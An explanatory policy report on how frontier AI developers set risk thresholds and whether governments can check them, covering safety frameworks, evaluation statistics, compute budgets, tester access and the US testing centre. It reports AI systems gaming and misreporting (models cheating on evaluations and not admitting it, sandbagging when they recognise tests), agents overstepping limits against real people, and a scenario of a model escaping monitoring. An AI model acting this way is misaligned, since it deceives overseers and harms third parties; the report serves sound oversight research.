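# Can Governments Verify the AI Risk Thresholds That Developers Set?

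## What is an AI risk threshold, and who sets it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Few companies can afford to train one. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI are among the best known, and each has published a safety framework, which is a policy that names the severe risks the company tests its models for and the steps it will take if a model becomes able to cause them. A threshold in such a policy is the point at which the company stops releasing a model as usual and adds extra protection. Developers set these thresholds themselves, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean, so a government that wants to know how dangerous a new model is usually starts from the developer's own assessment.

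### Risk, capability and computing power

A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm, which depends on how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. Older dangerous industries often set safety limits this way. Airliner designers, for instance, must show that a failure that would bring down the aircraft is likely less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody has the accident records to calculate such a figure for a language model that helps a terrorist, so AI developers use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that, once a model reaches it, triggers stronger safeguards against people misusing or stealing the model and against the model doing harm by itself. Developers use these thresholds because testers can measure much of what a model can do before its release, while how often people will later do harm with it is far harder to measure.

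The substitute is useful only to the extent that it tracks risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to link the two. The paper comes from SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. A company should first state the most harm it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It should then choose a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, and a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as the share of attacks they block. If the model reaches that score, the safeguards must meet that standard, and if they can't, the company must stop. The company also has to work out how the model's ability would lead to harm, and show that safeguards meeting the standard would keep the risk below the maximum it accepted.

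OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition specifies a severity but not a probability. OpenAI commits to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm but does not define "sufficiently".

The EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law instead base their thresholds on the amount of computing used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's duties begin above 10²⁶. These thresholds determine which companies have legal duties. Training compute is easy to count, but an inspector learns almost nothing from it about whether a model can break into a power company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under the California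 and EU rules and depends on their compute thresholds, while its separate Preparedness Framework does not. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also sets a far lower bar for catastrophe, counting a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Anyone who checks OpenAI's conduct therefore has to ask which definition of catastrophe a given decision rested on.

### One threshold from start to finish

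OpenAI's two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical, show how risk thresholds work in practice. Their wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying it in September 2026, when it gave its first Critical rating to the model Astra (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

The process begins with a threat scenario. Skilled labour limits how many attacks a criminal group or a hostile state can mount today. A model that could do this work would remove that limit, so attacks would increase and defenders would be in a weaker position than they are now. OpenAI adds a scenario with no attacker, in which a model that is good enough at hacking and can act alone for long stretches might get past the company's own sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI would then lose its means of tracking every other risk. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews and approves these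 scenarios. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and chair.

A model reaches the High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating a whole operation against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. It reaches Critical if, with no human help, it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them, from the mildest to the most severe. Security specialists call these attacks zero-day exploits, because the software's makers do not yet know about the flaws. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

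These definitions need interpretation. OpenAI does not define how hard a "reasonably hardened" target is, or how many systems make "many". An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High level vague and pointed to a gap in it, since a model might give human hackers an enormous boost well before it automates anything. Two honest assessors could disagree about whether such a model counts as High, because that depends on how they read the word "including", which OpenAI placed before its examples of automation.

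OpenAI then runs a set of automated evaluations, each with a cut-off score that the company fixes beforehand and calls an indicative threshold. If the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence, specialists investigate by hand. For Astra, they targeted a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do through tools, prompting, further training and computing budget. OpenAI aims to test a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools available. It still treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because someone may get more out of the same model later.

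The cut-offs are numerical, and the company chooses them. The biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) are an example. For a set of 322 virology questions, OpenAI set the cut-off at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. It had no such human benchmark for a newer test, in which the model predicts how mutations change a protein's behaviour. For that test it chose 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI says that setting this figure is difficult.

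Scoring rules can matter as much as the cut-off. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge with a cut-off of 80%, Astra scored 63% on its actual answers and 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI took the cautious approach and used the higher score. An outsider who saw only one score could not have known that the result depended on how OpenAI counted refusals.

When a model scores above the cut-off, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group still has to decide whether it has crossed the threshold, has not, or needs more study. The group uses a Capabilities Report that includes the test results, and OpenAI describes the decision as a holistic judgement on all the evidence. This discretion can favour caution. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were.

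Safeguards come last. At the High level in cybersecurity OpenAI requires:

- security controls against theft of the model
- protection against misuse before outside release
- protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use

A Safeguards Report lists each way the harm could occur, the measures against it, the evidence that those measures work and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone they designate, decides what to do, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership may also decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse the decision.

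The Critical level is stricter but less complete. It requires safeguards while a model is still in development, but the 2025 framework doesn't define the standard those safeguards must meet. It only requires OpenAI to halt further development until the company has specified one. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, when Astra was already suspected of reaching it, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a revision. Two weeks later, the company rated Astra Critical under the 2025 wording and described the matching safeguards in a blog post.

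Nobody outside OpenAI has a vote at any of these steps. The company may take advice from the US government on which risks to track. If it decides that a model warrants deeper testing, it will work with independent testers "when available and feasible".

### From company policy to international promise

The practice dates from 2023, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed the idea of a "responsible scaling policy". Anthropic adopted the first one that September. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic defined levels of capability and attached to each a set of required protections, called AI Safety Levels. If it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its first Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI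 (2025) called "a living document". Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

That same month, governments turned this practice into a pledge. At the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by South Korea and Britain, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate protection. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. The signatories accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and that their home governments should have a say in the definitions "as appropriate". The commitments were voluntary and gave governments no right of inspection.

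Twelve companies had frameworks by late 2025, and the early ones had already changed. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable protections. The change is smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI previously scored a model with its safeguards on and now rates the underlying ability and judges the safeguards separately.

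A clause about competitors allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and find no meaningful increase in overall risk. It must also say publicly what it is doing and stay more protective than the rival. The safeguards OpenAI requires at a given threshold can therefore depend on what another company has done.

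Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its policy, in force from 24 February 2026. Every version up to 2.2 had contained the promise to pause, as GovAI notes, but version 3.0 no longer makes it unconditionally. Anthropic now separates what it recommends to the whole industry from what it will do alone, and an appendix ties some of its commitments to the position of competitors. The AI Safety Levels have moved to an appendix, replaced by a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, with provisions for outside reviewers. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a gain in transparency and accountability. Outside checkers now have more documents to read but fewer fixed rules to hold the company to.

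Anthropic had revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four more times by 8 July 2026, when it published version 3.4 with the same main headings as 3.0. To judge whether Anthropic kept its commitments on a model from that spring, an outsider would first have to find out which of the five versions was in force at the time. Anthropic makes this easier by keeping the old versions online and posting marked-up comparisons for most of them.

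The frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta follow the same broad design. The table gives the date of each version it describes.

| Framework | What triggers stronger measures | What the company then does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | The company's overall assessment of a model's risks, with the older AI Safety Levels in an appendix | Publishes Risk Reports, some with outside review, and works towards a safety roadmap | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
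| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research | Makes a written case that the risk is acceptable before outside release, and tightens security | An internal governance body |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Whether the model gives significant help towards a catastrophe (High) or would uniquely enable one (Critical), in cyber or in chemical and biological weapons | High: holds back release until safeguards lower the risk. Critical: stops development | A leadership team |

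Meta's wording is the hardest to check. Whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack depends on what else attackers can get, so evaluators can't determine this by testing the model alone.

### What outsiders can and cannot read from the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed outside assessment of these documents. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who is in charge. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, under a version of its policy that predates 3.0, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company will accept, which is the criterion closest to a true risk threshold.

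For governments, Stelling and colleagues' findings about verification matter more than the percentages. Companies qualify their most important steps, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate." If a company has written only that it may consider a pause, no evidence could show that it broke its word. Many companies also promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them now, so a regulator cannot yet judge whether those safeguards are adequate. It is also not always clear who could stop a release. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own use than as a means of holding it to account.

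The paper acknowledges some limits. It relies on documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. It gave credit for any commitment that was present, without judging its quality, and another team might have scored some items differently.

Whether 18% is a bad score depends on the study's criteria, which are open to dispute. They adapt practice in nuclear power, aviation and finance, through a scheme that Siméon Campos and others proposed in 2025. Campos is also an author of the study, so he helped assess the companies against criteria based on his own proposal. The comparison with those industries is a bigger problem. A reactor has a fixed design, so engineers can count how often its valves fail, and banks have decades of loss data. But a frontier model has a successor within months, there is no series of AI-assisted catastrophes to count, and some of the danger comes from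 people who adapt to safeguards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wants structured, evidence-based arguments for the safety of each large training run, but regards the rigour of aviation or nuclear power as a distant aim because unforeseen complexity appears at each new level of capability.

Stelling and colleagues grant that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they argue that the AI industry has to do more of its thinking in advance than aviation, which learned from its crashes, because the first serious AI accident might be irreversible.

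The objection is strongest for the risk analysis marks. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would still score only 39% there, which suggests that the methods do not exist yet. The objection is weaker for governance, where such a company would score 75% but the median is 20%, and where improvements such as appointing a risk officer or an internal auditor require no new science. Across all the criteria, the company would score 54%, three times the median, although no company has yet tried to combine all these practices.

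The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, likewise pointed to the lack of quantitative risk thresholds. Developers have reasons for defining their thresholds in words. OpenAI tracks only dangers that are "net new", meaning harms that nobody could bring about on that scale or at that cost without frontier AI, and such harms have no past frequency to calculate from. Test scores are also an unreliable basis for a hard limit. They understate what a model may do with better tools, and they can be misleading in other ways. OpenAI retired one protein test partly because some versions of its model had worked out, from a variable name in the test's software, that each question had exactly one right answer. A threshold defined in words leaves a company room to discount a score like that, which it would have to act on if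 it were bound to a number.

These are good reasons to expect any probability to be rough, but weaker reasons to keep it private. OpenAI writes in its document for California and the EU that it already estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. The document includes none of those estimates, and no figure above which the company would refuse to release a model. A regulator could compare even an estimate with very wide margins of error with the company's later decision on whether to release the model.

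## What must a government know to check a threshold?

If OpenAI published its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, a regulator would still need to know whether the estimate was reliable. Verification means checking a developer's threshold, test result or safeguard with evidence that the developer does not control. Such evidence is scarce because the developer controls the model and keeps the test records.

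A developer knows things about its model and its conduct that the government does not. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and they distinguish hidden facts from hidden conduct. An illness that a life insurance buyer knows about and the insurer does not is a hidden fact. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking ability, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public learned of it. During those weeks, the model's existence was a hidden fact to anyone Anthropic had not told.

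Hidden conduct is behavior that an outsider can't observe, such as how carefully a driver drives once insured. A developer might promise to test a model with its best tools, then give the test team two days and a small budget. The resulting low score would look the same as a low score from a thorough test. A government can learn a hidden fact from a single disclosure, but it can detect hidden conduct only by watching for longer or by inspecting records that the developer made at the time.

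### Five questions and the evidence for each

Checking a threshold involves five separate questions, and most of them need more than access to the model.

| Question | Evidence needed | Who holds it | Is querying the model enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the accepted level of risk low enough? | Estimates of likelihood and harm, and a decision about how much harm is tolerable | Developers and intelligence agencies hold the estimates; the decision is political | No, and no deeper access would settle it |
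| Does the test measure the danger it names? | Test questions, scoring rules, transcripts and the threat scenario | Developer, though government specialists may understand the danger better | No, reviewers need the documents |
| Did testers draw out the model's full ability? | A version without safeguards, its raw reasoning, further training and a large computing budget | Developer | Partly, if the version has no safeguards |
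| Do the safeguards work? | The system as released, plus the settings and error rates of its filters | Developer | Partly, since an attack can expose a failure but not prove there are none |
| Does the company keep its promises over time? | Dated records of internal models and decisions, monitoring logs and staff interviews | Developer and its staff | No |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to the model into three levels. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the outputs. They may also see the model's written reasoning, or get a "helpful-only" version that the company has not trained to refuse. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and lets testers train the model further on their own data. White-box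 access lets them read and alter everything that happens inside the model as it runs. Charnock and colleagues separately consider time and information about the model, such as its training data and the company's own test results. A tester with complete access to a model for three days may learn less than one with ordinary access for a month.

Whether a threshold sits at an acceptable level of risk is a political judgement about how to weigh catastrophe against benefit, and no amount of access can settle it. Suppose everyone agreed that releasing a certain model carries a one in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. That averages one death every ten years, and some people would accept that risk for a useful technology. Others would object that a thousand deaths at once are worse than a thousand separate accidents, or that the people at risk never agreed to it and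 won't share the profits. A government still needs facts to make this judgement well, including the company's own estimates and intelligence on who might attempt an attack.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers deciding when to act. Acting too early may entrench useless rules, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Judging whether a test measures the intended danger requires specialist knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, gives two examples in its report on third-party assessments. A test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon. A "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters, may measure skill at puzzles. Reviewers can spot such problems from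 the test's design without running it. Governments may have an advantage in classified areas, where the Forum accepts that developers may lack the data or expertise for testing.

A score can also mislead because the model cheated. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same tools. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reported that the estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered none of its figures robust.

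The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, found the same behaviour more widely. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems that were not the target. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. The institute therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a result. A government that relies on a developer's test would also need the transcripts from that test, because the total score doesn't show how the model earned it.

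Testers need a model's safeguards off to learn what it can do, but they need them on to learn whether the public is protected. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests with the cyber safeguards disabled and warns that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public deployment. Testers can attack the released system through ordinary access, and a single success proves a weakness. If their attacks fail, they can't tell how close they came unless they also test each filter separately and see the score at which it blocks a request and how often it misses requests it should block. Documents are a poor substitute for this testing because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, they describe the intended design, which may differ from what is running.

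Whether a company keeps its promises is the hardest question to answer from outside, because the answer changes over time. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes two versions of Mythos Preview that Anthropic supplied some time apart. The later version was the first model to complete a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had not released a new model in between, so a government that tested only at each launch would have missed the improvement.

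A company may never launch a model that it uses only internally. The model's weights, the numbers produced by training, don't record who approved its use or whether anyone read the monitoring alerts. Inspectors would have to get that from logs, minutes and interviews with staff. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) asked companies how much safety testing they require before broad internal use. An inspector would still have to find out whether people follow the rules the companies described.

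METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took a more direct approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies instead of particular releases and designed the exercise to be repeatable. Participation was voluntary, and any company could have left without the public finding out.

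### Why a failed attempt proves little

Testers often report that a model did not manage some dangerous task. How reassuring this is depends on how many times they tried. Suppose a model fails in all of 20 independent attempts. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

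If testers see no success in 20 attempts, they can rule out success rates above about 14%, but not a rate of 5% or 10%. If the true rate were 5%, they would still see no success more than a third of the time.

An attacker may be able to make more attempts than the testers did. If the true success rate is 5%, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A model could therefore fail every test and still be very likely to succeed for an attacker who kept trying. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, testers would need 299 failures in a row. Some of UK AISI's simulated attacks use up to 100 million tokens per attempt (a token is a word or a piece of one), so 299 attempts could use up to about 30 billion tokens.

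These figures depend on the assumptions that every attempt has the same chance of success, that no attempt affects another, and that the testers recognise a success. They also depend on the test resembling the real task, and on the attacker having the same tools as the testers and being able to keep trying after 49 failures. That last assumption is more realistic for a criminal who sends attacks to many companies than for a terrorist who may get only one chance to release a pathogen.

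Attempts are often not independent. The 5% could come from a model that always succeeds against one kind of target in 20 and never against the rest. Testers who picked one target at random and attacked it 20 times would then see no success 95% of the time, and they would learn no more from 20 failures than from one. An attacker who stuck to one random target would have a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, however often they tried, while one who tried 50 different targets would still have a 92% chance. Testers learn more by varying the targets, prompts and tools than by repeating the same run.

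Earlier attempts can also make later ones more likely to succeed, because a model may learn from its mistakes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. The extra submissions raised the success rate by 9 percentage points when the models got no feedback and by 25 points when they learned whether each answer was right. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, so the calculation for independent attempts may understate the chance that repeated attempts succeed.

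Successes are stronger evidence than failures. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs with safeguards off. If the runs were independent, its success rate under those conditions is above 78%, with 95% confidence. Once testers have excluded cheating, even one success shows that a model can do a task, whereas no number of failures shows that it can't. This supports OpenAI's practice of assuming the worse case when its tests are inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models for the same reason, in case the models helped novices develop biological weapons.

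### How effort changes the score

The statistics above describe one way of running the test, and the same model may succeed far more often with a larger computing budget. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, measured this effect in up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks. For most of the sets, they allowed far more tokens per attempt than testers usually do. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, increasing the budget from the usual one million tokens to ten million raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. On 71 hacking tasks, all ten models' scores were still rising when the budget ran out at 50 million tokens, so even these scores were minimum estimates.

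UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) shows that a model's measured hacking ability depends on how many tokens the tester lets it use. About 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed its simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with less than 30 million. A tight budget hurts performance most on the longest tasks, because models need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably complete hacking tasks that take people about two hours. With 50 million, they could reliably complete tasks that take about 14 hours. The same models could therefore fall below or above a threshold of, say, a full working day of skilled hacking, depending on how many tokens the tester allowed.

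A low budget can still be a sensible choice. UK AISI has used the 2.5 million token cap so that it can compare models over several years, and says that this understates what they can do. The danger is treating these scores as estimates of the most a model could do. The budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. For models released in the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

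A larger compute budget doesn't always improve a model's results. McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain from a larger budget on medical questions, or from nearly doubling an already large one on a set of software engineering tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), from a joint exercise by several countries' testers, describes a model that regularly ran out of tokens but improved only negligibly when given many more. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a larger budget helped models attack practice systems but didn't meaningfully help them investigate attacks as defenders. UK AISI suspects that the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, as in hacking and programming, and smaller where feedback is slow or unreliable.

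A regulator therefore can't correct a low-budget score by adding a fixed amount. It needs the scores at several budgets, and it needs to know whether they had levelled off when testing stopped. A developer that has already run the longest tests can supply these figures with little extra work, because it can work out from the same records how far the model had got at any smaller budget.

### Models that recognise a test

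Models can often tell when someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at LASR Labs and UK AISI, showed 12 models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one random record of each kind, the best model would rate the test record as more test-like 89% of the time and the weakest 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three closed model families compared, the newest model did best. The researchers acknowledge that asking about tests may prompt a suspicion the model would not otherwise have had, and that nobody can be sure it answers honestly.

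A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. OpenAI says this awareness has already influenced the results of some evaluations of whether models behave well. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found no serious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But the model remarked so often that it was in a test that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments, according to the passage of Anthropic's report that Ivanov quotes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case in which the tester declined to issue any assessment.

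Anthropic had access to the model's internals, so it could go further and suppress an internal signal that separates tests from ordinary conversations. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2026) gives a cleaner demonstration, because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. They trained a model to add a harmless note to its code mainly during tests. They then adjusted its internal activity to make it write code in tests as it would for real users. Outside testers who can only send prompts cannot use this technique, so for most leading models they have to rely on the developer to apply it and report the result.

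Recognising a test does not always change how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked on being in a test. Most of the evidence on both sides concerns how a model chooses to behave, but a capability threshold raises the slightly different question of whether a model would hide an ability. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, explains that a model might underperform on a test of hacking or biology if it recognised that a high score could lead to retraining or withdrawal. The studies described here show that models have the awareness this would require, but not how often a model fails a dangerous task on purpose. Testers can partly check for this by training the model further on the task, which can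 bring out abilities it does not show when asked.

### Why developers limit access

A rival company or a hostile state would also want much of the evidence a government would want. Charnock and colleagues favour wider access but describe several risks. Testers with white-box access might be able to reconstruct parts of the model, and even the grey-box probabilities can reveal its size and design. Training records contain trade secrets about how a company selects and filters its data. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to help with a cyberattack, and a leaked description of the filters would show attackers how to get past them. An assessor who works for several developers could unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. Supervising access also takes staff time and can delay a release.

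UK AISI's experience gives developers some reason for caution. The institute disclosed on its blog that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a software supply-chain attack, which compromises code that other people rely on. In October 2026 it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Nobody stole a model, but the incident shows that a tester needs secure facilities as well as permission.

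Most of the proposed remedies are ordinary practice in other industries. The model can stay on the company's servers while testers reach it through a controlled connection. Charnock and colleagues say this connection could support some grey-box and white-box tools as well as prompts. Accounts can expire automatically, logs can record every action, and inspectors can read sensitive documents in a secure room on the company's premises. Confidentiality agreements and background checks cover the people involved. Access can also increase with the stakes. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access would suit a model with a large jump in ability, or one whose release depends on the result.

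These measures address concerns about theft fairly well, since testers don't need a copy of the weights. They protect trade secrets less well. The Frontier Model Forum warns that outsiders may be unable to repeat some tests exactly if the methods would reveal sensitive information or depend on systems the company can't safely share. Cryptographic tools may eventually help. A zero-knowledge proof, for instance, lets a company prove a statement about its data without showing the data. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at the scale of a frontier model.

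When the model stays on the company's servers, a remote tester also has to trust that the model being tested is the one the company will release, with the settings it has described. An inspector could compare the tested version with the release version on site, or repeat some of the tests after release, but only if the company keeps the tested version available.

Confidentiality can also limit what the tester may publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had received sensitive information. Under the terms METR negotiated for its pilot with the four companies a few months earlier, each company could remove its own non-public information from the report, but none could block publication.

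## What staff, money and access do government testers have?

A government can check a developer's threshold only if it employs people who can run long tests, read the transcripts and keep a dangerous model secure. In the United States, this is the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. Britain has UK AISI, and the European Union has the AI Office, a part of the European Commission that also enforces the AI Act. CAISI has the smallest budget of the three, although most of the companies whose thresholds need checking are American.

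### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration created it in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* notes that the testing continued after Donald Trump returned to office, despite expectations that the institute would turn from AI safety to acceleration. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), he wanted it to give more attention to the potential of commercial AI while continuing its work on safety and vulnerabilities.

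The centre has had three heads since April 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall took over, signed up three more companies in May and left in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) described his departure as a resignation and reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would stand in. A letter from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published in August, cited press reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Raman was still acting director in early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

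By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had ordered the executive branch on September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the US Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. The centre's agreements and most of its published work still carry the older name.

The centre may also have new bosses. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both to co-manage the centre six months earlier. So Raman formally heads the centre while also running NIST, but at least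 some of the centre's direction comes from the White House.

Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would struggle to tell, because in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The small centre's duties were already in tension. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among them both testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

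### What CAISI's agreements provide

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda. The companies let CAISI test models before and after public release and do other research. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, some on leading models that were still unreleased.

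The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies. CAISI's own mandate is to lead the unclassified evaluations, so for secret work it depends on partners. It finds them through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the institute set up in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the founding members:

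- the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. They lend specialists and equipment, design tests together and run joint exercises in which they try to make a model do harm. Their help is almost indispensable for testing nuclear risks, because the people who can recognise a dangerous answer about weapon design mostly work in government laboratories and can't explain to a company what makes it dangerous.

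A seat on the taskforce doesn't guarantee access to every model. CISA, which helps defend the country's power grids and water systems, still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

The agreements are voluntary and contain nothing a regulator could enforce. A company has no duty to submit a model, and CAISI has no power to delay a release if it dislikes the results. The government hasn't published the terms, so outsiders can't check how many days the testers get, whether developers must provide a version without safeguards or just tend to, or who decides what CAISI may say afterwards. These details determine how much weight a CAISI result deserves. In August the White House finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported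 in September that the White House had not released the document.

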